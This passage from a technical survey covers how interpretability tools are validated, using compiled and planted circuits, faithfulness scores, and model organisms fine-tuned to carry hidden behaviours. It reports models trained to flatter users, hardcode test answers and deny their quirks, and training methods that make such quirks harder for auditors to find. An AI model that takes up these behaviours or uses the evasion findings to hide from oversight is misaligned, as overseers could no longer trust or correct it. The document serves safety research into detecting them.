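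Circuits found by people also vary in how well they work. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, kept each published circuit intact and replaced the activations on the model's other connections with activations from other prompts. With the IOI circuit, the model still gave its original answer 99% of the time. With a circuit for completing Python documentation, it did so only 34% of the time, and circuits of the same size found by ACDC averaged 36%. Closely matching that published circuit would therefore be weak evidence that a tool works.

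AI agents may have already memorized the IOI circuit. Haklay and colleagues include an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's heads and their roles, apparently from memory. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, avoid the need for a human answer by writing the algorithm first. Their compiler, Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

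**is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0**

**output = average of is_x over the current and earlier positions**

Tracr first draws a graph of these operations and lists the values that each variable can take. It turns the first line into an MLP, since that step looks at one token at a time, and the second into an attention head, since it combines several positions. It then assigns these parts to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. For the input "xacx", leaving out the start token, the model computes:

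| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to each token so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Output of the attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The finished model has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. A circuit-finding tool should therefore return the first MLP and the second attention layer. It should also find that the head in that layer gets its values from the first MLP and attends based on token positions.

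This small program suggests why ACDC did badly on two compiled models when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Token positions are the same in every prompt of equal length, so swapping in the positions from another prompt changes nothing, and ACDC would delete a connection that the program depends on. Zeros remove the positions, and they do no harm elsewhere because the unused parts of a compiled model already output zero.

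Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that they have no layer normalisation, most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The counting model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It had apparently switched to a different way of encoding each token's destination, so the program no longer described it exactly. The researchers call tests on compiled models a minimum requirement, not a full validation.

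### Training a network around a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024; not the Gupta who worked on ROME) train an ordinary transformer to follow a specified algorithm, assigning each step to a component of the network. During training, they run the network on one input, replace an assigned component's activation with its value from another input, and make the same replacement in the algorithm. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs.

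Earlier researchers had introduced this procedure, but it leaves the other components unconstrained. Take the algorithm 3x + 2, and suppose one component has the job of computing 3x. The network might also contain two spare components that write x and −x, which cancel out:

| Run | Correct output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the assigned component from input 4 | 14 | 14 |
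| Input 1, with the first spare component from input 4 | 5 | 8 |

The older training method would accept this network because it checks only the first two rows. InterpBench adds a penalty for the third row, which trains the network to keep its output unchanged when a spare component's activation is replaced.

Of the benchmark's 86 small models, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The published evaluation focuses on 16 models, which the team trained until the models passed every replacement test on validation data.

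Two main pieces of evidence suggest that the InterpBench models resemble normally trained ones. In the example the paper shows, the InterpBench model's weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained network, while the compiled network's weights look very different. The team also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model for 11 tasks and measured accuracy after removing the parts ACDC rejected. Across thresholds, the InterpBench models' accuracy tracked that of normally trained models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. This is reasonable evidence that the models are realistic at this size, but each performs only one task.

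### Which tools found the planted circuits

ACDC did best on the 16 models. Subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, did clearly worse when applied to whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). If one result were picked at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues had found no clear gap when they used circuits identified mostly by people.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), a much faster method, did poorly. It estimates the effect of an edge without replacing anything:

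**EAP score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient at the clean activation**

EAP's gradient estimate fails where the model's response has levelled off. Suppose the output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives 0. The variant EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of that path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct.

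On InterpBench, EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Geng and colleagues later found that, on ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced at least 99.7% of the model's answers on average, while EAP's averaged 59% on one model and 26% on another.

This ranking may partly result from how the benchmark trains its models. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. Small gradients would put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary model.

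The planted circuits also have a weakness. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, components outside the circuit affected the output. This could be because the training penalty allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant, which stays the same when activations are swapped between inputs but disappears when they are set to zero. However, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct.

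Errors in converting a benchmark's known circuit to the format a tool returns can make a good tool look wrong. InterpBench specifies components, but many tools return edges. For one model, copying the listed edges gave a circuit of 30 edges, which Geng and colleagues found could leave out part of the computation. They needed 587 edges to reproduce what the benchmark's own code does. They confirmed the conversion with an equivalence test on ten models, in which every answer matched and the output scores differed by less than 10⁻¹². They excluded another model because its conversion remained unresolved.

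### Scoring circuits without a planted answer

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present a benchmark with four tasks and five models that scores circuits by their causal effect. On a pretrained model there is no planted circuit to compare with. The benchmark instead asks how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit works normally. A common version of this faithfulness score is

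**faithfulness = (circuit's result − corrupted result) ÷ (full model's result − corrupted result)**

The faithfulness is 3/4 if the full model prefers the correct name by 3, the corrupted run gives −1, and the circuit gives 2. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB computes this score for circuits of many sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a tool does well if it finds the most important parts first.

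Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best in the original comparison. Entrants in the shared task improved on these results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

MIB's second track tests how well tools find a variable inside a model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features were no better than individual neurons.

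MIB can test tools on the kind of model that people want to understand, and its scores aren't affected by mistakes in circuits identified by humans. However, it can't show that a particular edge is wrong, because two quite different circuits can both preserve the model's behaviour, and both would score well.

### When the higher score picks the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two circuits also behaves more like the model. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its full output probabilities with the model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the model's answer (or, for the year task, a valid answer), always filling in the rest of the model with activations from different prompts. They recorded a misranking when the more faithful circuit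 did worse on the second measure.

The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-level version of subnetwork probing 30 times each on 14 tasks. The table shows how often faithfulness ranked two circuits from the same tool in the wrong order. Each row corresponds to a different replacement for the activations outside the circuit in the faithfulness calculation.

| Replacement | Four tasks on pretrained models | Ten InterpBench models |
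|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks because, on the pretrained models, the worse circuit lost only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the tool. With 100 test prompts, each prompt counts for one percentage point, so many of these pairs were practically tied and their order could have been due to chance.

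In a separate experiment, the researchers made circuits by swapping some edges of a known circuit for others. On the pretrained models, 65% of the misrankings with zeros lost at least five points, compared with 12% of those with activations from other prompts. On the year-completion task, zeros misranked 53% of the pairs, about the same as random guessing.

Replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros also gave misleading faithfulness scores for a planted circuit. On one InterpBench model, an altered circuit scored higher than the planted one in 72% of comparisons, even though these higher-scoring circuits reproduced a share of answers 61 percentage points lower on average. With activations from other prompts instead of zeros, this happened in 1.1% of comparisons, and the altered circuits reproduced almost as many answers as the planted one. InterpBench allows constant activations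 outside its circuits, which may have made the results with zeros especially bad here, but this can't explain the failures on pretrained models.

Geng and colleagues argue that the misrankings occur because replacing activations outside a circuit changes the conditions in which it works. They tested this by restoring some of the original activations outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the order in 96 cases, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The explanation is plausible, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and some close pairs might flip in either direction. Applying the same search to correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct order.

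The study concerns behaviour, as its authors emphasise. A circuit that gives all the right answers may still work differently from the model, so even a perfect ranking on the study's second measure would not prove that a tool had found the model's mechanism.

### The right parts in the wrong combination

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, gives an example of a high score that hides a wrong mechanism. Erramilli used Tracr to compile a program that detects the letter A followed by B, in text made of A, B and C. The detector needs both letters, but many interpretability methods add up separate effects. If all letters are equally likely and independent, the best additive estimate of the detector is:

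| Last two letters | Detector | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 5/9 |
| Only one of the two matches | 0 | 2/9 |
| Neither matches | 0 | −1/9 |

This estimate explains exactly half of the detector's variance, and Erramilli measured about half. Adding a term for the two letters together explained all of the variance.

One version of the program stored the answer as a pair of true and false values. An additive reconstruction of those values explained 93% of their variance, but when Erramilli put it back into the model, it explained only about 55% of the variance in the output, compared with 100% for the version with the combined term. The additive version mostly captured the common case, in which the pattern is absent, and missed the rare but important case in which it is present.

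The additive method would have worked perfectly if Erramilli had included the finished detector among its variables. Whether a mechanism looks additive therefore depends partly on which variables the researcher chooses to measure.

In an artificial system with 64 components, Erramilli planted two separate effects and two pairwise interactions. Methods without interaction terms explained less than half of the variance in new tests, even with plenty of data. A method with those terms recovered the planted effects and interactions using 64 to 72 measurements, whereas testing every pair would take 2,016. A version that used only the pairs identified them correctly but explained 36% or 60% of the variance, depending on the size of the intervention.

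Erramilli then tested the IOI circuit, whose backup heads become important when the main name-copying heads stop working. On one prompt template, removing the three main heads reduced the preference for the correct name by 0.463, and removing eight backup heads reduced it by 0.350. Removing both groups reduced it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the two separate reductions. This reproduces the published backup effect and shows that testing heads one at a time can underestimate the importance of some of them.

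An additive model explained 75% of the variance when predicting new interventions. Adding the interaction between the main and negative heads raised this to 89%, while adding the interaction between the main and backup heads raised it only to 77%.

### CircuitKIT's check on IOI

CircuitKIT is a library of 13 circuit-finding algorithms. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested six of them on IOI in GPT-2 small. They took each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components and counted how many were among 15 heads from the published circuit. They also computed faithfulness twice, replacing activations outside the circuit first with corrupted activations and then with zeros.

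| Algorithm | Faithfulness, corrupted activations | Faithfulness, zeros | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so 15 components chosen at random would include 1.4 of the published heads on average. The three EAP methods clearly do better than chance, but ACDC does not, because a random choice would include two or more of those heads about 44% of the time.

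This is surprising, since the original ACDC did well on the same circuit. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores to forcing ACDC's variable set of edges into a fixed number of components. They may be right, but a bug in the library's version of ACDC could also produce low scores. Running the original ACDC code on the same prompts and converting its edges in the same way would help distinguish between these explanations.

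CD-T had the opposite result, with high faithfulness but no published heads. Twelve of its 15 components were MLPs, which the published list leaves out. Three heads chosen at random would all miss the list 72% of the time, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence about whether CD-T works. Seth and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and agreement with the published circuit are separate results, and that a library should report both.

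They also compared EAP-IG's circuits with random ones of the same size, on two tasks in six models. Every circuit beat its random counterpart, but on IOI the margin ranged from 1.2 times in Gemma-2-2B to 7.2 times in Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison matters because the circuits are large. The one in Llama kept 371 of 528 components (70%), and even a random one that size has a good chance of preserving some of the model's behaviour.

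With corrupted activations, faithfulness was at least 0.91 in all 12 cases. With zeros, it ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. Given the results of Geng and colleagues, the low figures are weak evidence that those circuits are wrong.

### What circuit-tracer can check

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library that contains ReplacementModel, the tool with the batching problem. The library builds circuits from learned features instead of whole heads. It gets these features from transcoders, which are networks similar to SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. The paper's opening example is subject–verb agreement, which earlier work had already traced with feature circuits. For a prompt that begins "The keys on the cabinet", the paper shows a circuit in Gemma-2-2B with a feature that responds to the ends of plural subjects.

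An example like this shows that the library can produce a sensible graph, but a partly wrong graph could also seem sensible to a reader. Hanna and colleagues therefore provide tools for changing a feature and measuring the effect on the output, so that users can test their interpretation.

The method also allows a stricter check of the code. The library holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. A developer can add up the incoming edges and any constants, then compare the total with the feature's actual input in the model. Another team released its own implementation of the algorithm at about the same time, so developers can also compare the two programs.

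The graph includes error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. These nodes keep the totals correct however bad the transcoders are, so matching totals would not show that the features explain the model. When a large share of the influence comes from error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms.

Induction heads would be a poor first test for circuit-tracer, although they are the usual one for a new library. What defines an induction head is how it selects where to attend, and circuit-tracer takes the attention pattern as given. A correct copy of the library could show information moving from the earlier token to the current one, but not why the head attended to that earlier token.

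## Models trained to have hidden behaviours

Researchers also test interpretability tools on models in which they have planted a behaviour, though they don't know what form it takes inside the model. They fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small dataset, until it has a quirk, a secret or a hidden goal. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour then studies the model with the tool, and the tool scores well if the investigator identifies it. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the animals that stand in for humans in medical research.

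Unlike a planted circuit, a planted behaviour has no known layers, heads or directions to compare with a tool's output. Finding the behaviour therefore shows that the tool was useful, but can't confirm that its activations or scores are correct. For example, a library that reads a neighbouring layer by mistake could still lead the investigator to the behaviour.

### Scoring a tool by what an investigator finds

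In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each model its behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to make the model less likely to admit it when asked.

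The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target, uses one extra tool and makes ten guesses. A third model then judges whether any guess is right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It generates many openings that the target continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

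The five tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points with the stronger training. Across all tools, average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest of the four sets of models to 22.2% on the hardest.

A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators asked generic questions about puzzles and code. On another model, which is sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16. A developer who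 saw only the result on the first model might suspect a bug in a working library.

### When asking the model works just as well

An investigator may also succeed because the model reveals its behaviour in conversation. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B. Each copy receives ten attributes and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a planted rule that depends on one to four of them. The researchers trained some copies to explain the rule correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to describe a wrong rule.

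One language model saw ten of the fine-tuned model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and inferred a rule. Another applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the fine-tuned model's decisions.

| Extra information | No explanation | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
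| RelP, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| circuit-tracer | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanation of itself was correct, asking for it worked at least as well as any tool. Otherwise, only gradient-based methods gave a consistent advantage. Zhong and colleagues also prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decisions beyond the examples and the explanation.

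Because the researchers knew which attributes mattered, they could also test the scores themselves. In 80 of the models, whether the rule used an attribute explained an extra 56% of the variance in RelP's scores but only an extra 2% in the logit lens's scores, which mostly depended on which attribute was being scored. This test is better evidence about a tool's scores than an investigator's success is, but it doesn't show where in the network the model computes the rule.

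### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many planted behaviours are unusually easy to see. They ran a model on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning and compared the residual stream at the middle layer, for each of the first five token positions:

**trace = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)**

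They translated this vector into words and also added it to the model's activations while it generated text. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the vector to a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced a heading about a cake-baking method.

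The researchers tested 33 models. An investigator with the traces and five prompts identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An investigator with 50 prompts but no traces did so for 39%. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two. In the third, replacing activations along other directions did similar damage, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

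A tool can therefore pass because the planted behaviour is unusually visible, and may do much worse on a behaviour that emerged during broad training. The strength of the trace also makes the test less likely to catch bugs. Investigators did about equally well with the trace from any of the first few positions, so a library with an off-by-one error in token position would probably still pass.

### One quirk, seven training methods

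Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much detection depends on the way a behaviour is trained in. They trained 61 models based on OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, each with one of three harmless quirks:

- It believes false facts about cakes, such as that they should bake at 450°F.
- It prefers Italian food when the user asks about food.
- It mentions submarines when the subject is military.

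The seven training methods use three kinds of data: example conversations and invented documents, both also used in AuditBench, and pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over the other. The researchers trained a finished model on each kind, with and without an equal amount of ordinary data, which gives six methods. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they repeated OLMo's original DPO stage with the quirk in less than 2.5% of the data.

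A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to investigate, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates. On relevant prompts, the rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. On unrelated prompts, no version included in the main results showed its quirk more than 1% of the time.

They then used four tools, mostly on the difference between each model's activations and those of a reference model without the quirk:

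- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. An investigator reads the descriptions and guesses the quirk.
- Steering adds the average difference to the model's activations, and an investigator compares the text it writes with and without this change.
- The logit lens and the Jacobian lens convert the difference into tokens, and a judge who knows the quirk adds up the probabilities of the relevant ones.

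Detection varied widely even though the quirks appeared at similar rates. The table gives logit-lens scores for the submarine quirk at the last two of OLMo's 16 layers.

| Training method | Mentions submarines on military prompts | Score at layer 14 | Score at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO with ordinary data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
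| Conversations with ordinary data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At layer 15, the highest score is 20 times the lowest. The model trained on conversations alone scores highest there but lowest at layer 14, so an off-by-one error in a library's layer numbering could reverse a conclusion about which training method leaves the clearest trace. The reference model matters even more. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the conversation-trained model's activations, instead of to the difference between them and the reference model's, its layer 15 score fell from 0.687 to about 0.00001.

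No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, tools and base models. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO made quirks hard to find. Its models had the lowest or second-lowest scores, or very nearly so, with activation oracles and steering for every quirk and both base models. With activation oracles, accuracy averaged 10.8% for integrated DPO models and 41.1% across all trained models.

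Part of this gap may arise because an integrated model differs from its starting point by a whole stage of ordinary training, so the quirk makes up less of the difference. But Minder and colleagues found that investigators did about as well when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training. A larger difference therefore doesn't necessarily hide the trace of narrow fine-tuning.

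Chance differences in training probably don't explain the results either. The researchers retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order, and detection varied much less between these runs than between methods. But the tools were generally bad at detecting the cake quirk, so detection had less room to vary. The study also used only small models and harmless quirks.

### Mixing in ordinary data

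Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text to the fine-tuning data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. In their experiments, even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, investigators' average scores fell to 2 or below on a scale of 1 to 5. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so some of the drop may reflect a weaker behaviour.

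Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally frequent and found no reliable benefit from adding ordinary data. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This may be because a diluted quirk can need more training to reach the same rate. For the cake quirk in OLMo, DPO used about 6,750 quirk examples with ordinary data and 2,688 without it, and the extra examples may have restored some of the trace.

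In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions 20 times. A model fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible answers to "Who are you?", while the original GPT-4.1 gave one consistent answer. Adding harmless data restored normal consistency in two other fine-tuned models, but the researchers ran only a few trials.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against routinely adding chat data. They trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. The activation traces were already negligible without chat data, so adding it could not usefully reduce them.

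### More varied and less damaged models

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on several versions of each behaviour that differ in training method and base model but show the behaviour at similar rates. Their results and AuditBench's support this, since a developer who used only one version could conclude that a tool works well or that it is useless, depending on the version.

They also suggest a cheaper alternative to integrated DPO, which is to train a student model on the responses of a teacher model that already has the quirk and comes from a different base model. Activation oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy on these students, and only 6.0% on those whose teacher had learned its quirk from DPO on a finished model. The students may be harder to investigate because they learn from a model's ordinary writing instead of from unnatural training data. They are useful as hard test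 cases, though their difficulty doesn't show that they are realistic.

Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In their medical models, the Jacobian lens showed more of the race bias when medical accuracy was better, but less of the gender bias when chat quality was better. These are only correlations, so they don't show that repairing a model would change what a tool finds.

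To limit the damage, the researchers recommend DPO over training directly on target answers, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

**new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights**

In one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent, but values of 0.6 or less weakened it too much. Reducing q moved the weights back towards the original model's, which also brought medical accuracy and written reasoning closer to the original's.

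### Unmodified models and other negative controls

An unmodified model may already have some of the planted behaviour. The original OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its responses to military prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove existing quirks from Llama, so the judge could mark an investigator wrong for reporting a real problem.

Running the investigator on the unmodified model would show how often it names the same behaviours when they haven't been planted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its ten guesses include "flattery" for 80% of models trained to flatter and 60% of unmodified ones. The investigator would then be only 1.33 times as likely to guess flattery when it had been planted, so an 80% success rate would greatly overstate the tool's value.

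Szablewski and colleagues used several negative controls, some of which revealed problems. In one, they gave an investigator ordinary responses without steering. The investigator could often identify the submarine quirk in OLMo models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of their main results.

The judge for one quirk also scored models with a different quirk. With activation oracles at layer 7, the submarine judge wrongly detected the submarine quirk in up to about 6% of cases for Italian-food models, almost entirely because of one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. At layer 14, there were no such errors.

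Sparse autoencoders did poorly on these controls. On unrelated prompts, only one of the 12 models scored above the level expected from noise, at 0.062 against 0.057. On prompts about food or military subjects, more models scored above that level, but so did the unmodified Gemma when the researchers used activations without subtracting a reference. A latent for submarines can respond to a military prompt in any model, so without the unmodified Gemma for comparison, a developer could easily have mistaken that response for the planted quirk.

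## Which errors each kind of check catches

The earlier cases involve five kinds of check: recovering a published effect, repeating an analysis on an untrained network, comparing the library with the original model (an equivalence test), looking for a planted answer, and comparing a fast routine with a slow, direct computation on random inputs. The table shows which errors each one catches. "Yes" means that a well-designed check should catch the error, "partly" that it depends on the details, and "no" that the error would normally get through. Entries marked "case" are based on a documented bug, a deliberately inserted one, or a documented failure of a method. The other entries are based on reasoning.

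| Error | Published effect | Untrained network | Equivalence test | Planted answer | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or position | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Swapped heads | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong scale | No | No | Yes (case) | Partly | Yes |
| Intervention that changes nothing | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Wrong gradients | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
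| Wrong formula | Partly (case) | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Bad batching | No | No | Yes (case) | No | Partly |
| Unsound method | Partly (case) | Partly (case) | No | Partly (case) | No |

The equivalence column assumes that the developer compares activations at every layer and head. Comparing only the final outputs would miss most labelling errors.

Testing a library against published induction heads catches wrong layer or head labels better than testing it against a refusal direction, because the expected answer is a specific set of heads. Running the library on an untrained network doesn't catch these errors, because it mislabels that network in the same way as the trained one. Comparing two routines on random inputs doesn't catch them either, because both routines receive the same arrays, whichever layer those arrays are supposed to come from.

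Reproducing a published effect doesn't catch errors of scale, because they don't change rankings and researchers tune steering strengths anyway. An equivalence test can catch them because it compares the numbers directly. When the TransformerLens developers disabled FalconMamba's extra normalisation, an equivalence test clearly showed the difference.

A hook that discards its edit passes an equivalence test perfectly, because the output is exactly what it would have been without the hook. To catch this error, the developer can change an activation by hand, run the remaining layers separately and compare the results. The slow computation for a gradient is to move the input x by a small amount ε in each direction:

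**gradient ≈ (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) ÷ 2ε**

A finite-difference check compares the derivative a routine returns with (f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) ÷ 2ε. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, with ε = 0.01, the formula gives (9.0601 − 8.9401) ÷ 0.02 = 6, so a routine that returned 3 or −6 would fail.

A check against a published effect is most likely to miss a wrong formula. ROME's key mismatch slightly raised the success rate on single edits, and the Frobenius norm bug highlighted the heads that the researchers were looking for. A check against a planted circuit can miss the error too, if the circuit is the kind that the wrong formula favours. Random numbers contain no induction heads, so a formula can't get the right answer on them by favouring induction heads. It is best to test one routine at a time. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022), which tests individual functions in deep learning libraries, notes that rounding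 differences can cause false alarms and that comparing whole models amplifies these differences.

Batching errors appear only when prompts of different lengths run together, and most of the other checks never batch prompts this way. Running the same prompt alone and in a padded batch exposed the problem with GPT-2's position numbers.

No check in the table gets an unqualified "yes" for catching an unsound method. Untrained networks revealed a flaw in the sentiment probe, and planted features revealed one in the SCR metric when an oracle autoencoder scored below many trained ones. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts a low bar, and lists partially trained models and models with only some blocks randomised as further comparisons. Published effects have a mixed record. Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions showed that a test didn't work at one token,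 but Chanin closely reproduced a published SCR score without finding any sign that the metric was poor.

The published-effect column has only one "yes", but the check is still worth running. It uses many parts of the library together, so it can reveal integration errors that nobody thought to test for.

### Breaking the library on purpose

A developer can test the reasoning behind the table by inserting bugs and counting how many each check catches. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They make a copy of the program with one small error, called a mutant, and run the tests. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

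In *The Unit Test Quality of Deep Learning Libraries*, Jia, Zhong and Huang made 1,545 mutants (copies with a deliberately inserted bug) of TensorFlow, Keras and Theano. The libraries' own tests caught a little over 60% of the bugs in files they tested directly, but fewer than half of those in files they tested only indirectly. Reproducing a published effect also tests most of an interpretability library only indirectly.

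Even these figures are flattering. More than 60% of the bugs caught in directly tested files caused an exception instead of failing a check on a value. Checks on values therefore caught at most about a quarter of all the bugs in those files, and the bugs that matter most in interpretability are the ones that don't crash. The results also varied with the type of change. Adding up the three libraries gives:

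| Inserted change | Caught |
|---|---|
| Swap an arithmetic operator, such as plus for minus | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| Add 1 to a number | 108 of 199 (54%) |
| Swap True and False | 33 of 98 (34%) |

Mistakenly adding 1 to a number can make a library read the wrong layer. One of the surviving True–False mutants changed whether a function normalises its result by default. The tests missed it because they always set that option explicitly.

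Other machine-learning software seems no better tested. *Automatic Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* reports an average mutation score of 21.3% for the libraries it examined. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of 9,129 deep learning projects, found that 68% of those sampled had no unit tests.

No published study appears to have applied mutation testing to an interpretability library. The closest is *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), which inserts one fault at a time into a transformer. A fault can change the stored weights, such as by multiplying them by a constant, or change a computation while the model runs, such as by replacing the attention mask with zeros. The software verifies each fault and then restores the original model. Developers could insert bugs into a library's hooks in much the same way.

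Some deep learning researchers use "mutation testing" to mean altering a trained model, so the term can be confusing here. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning* questions whether current deep learning practice matches the original meaning. To test an interpretability library, the developer has to break the library's code, because a correct library would report an altered model accurately. Chanin's autoencoder with shuffled decoder directions is a partial precedent, because it imitates an indexing bug and two of the five metrics barely changed.

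In this invented example, a developer inserts ten bugs into a library, one at a time, and reruns the induction-head check on GPT-2 small. The check passes if all five published heads are in the top ten. The results in the table are inferred from the check's design, not measured.

| Inserted bug | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layer labels one too high | Yes | The published labels now belong to other heads |
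| Head labels one too high | Yes | The published labels now belong to other heads |
| Query and key positions swapped | Yes | The score reads attention to later tokens, which is always zero |
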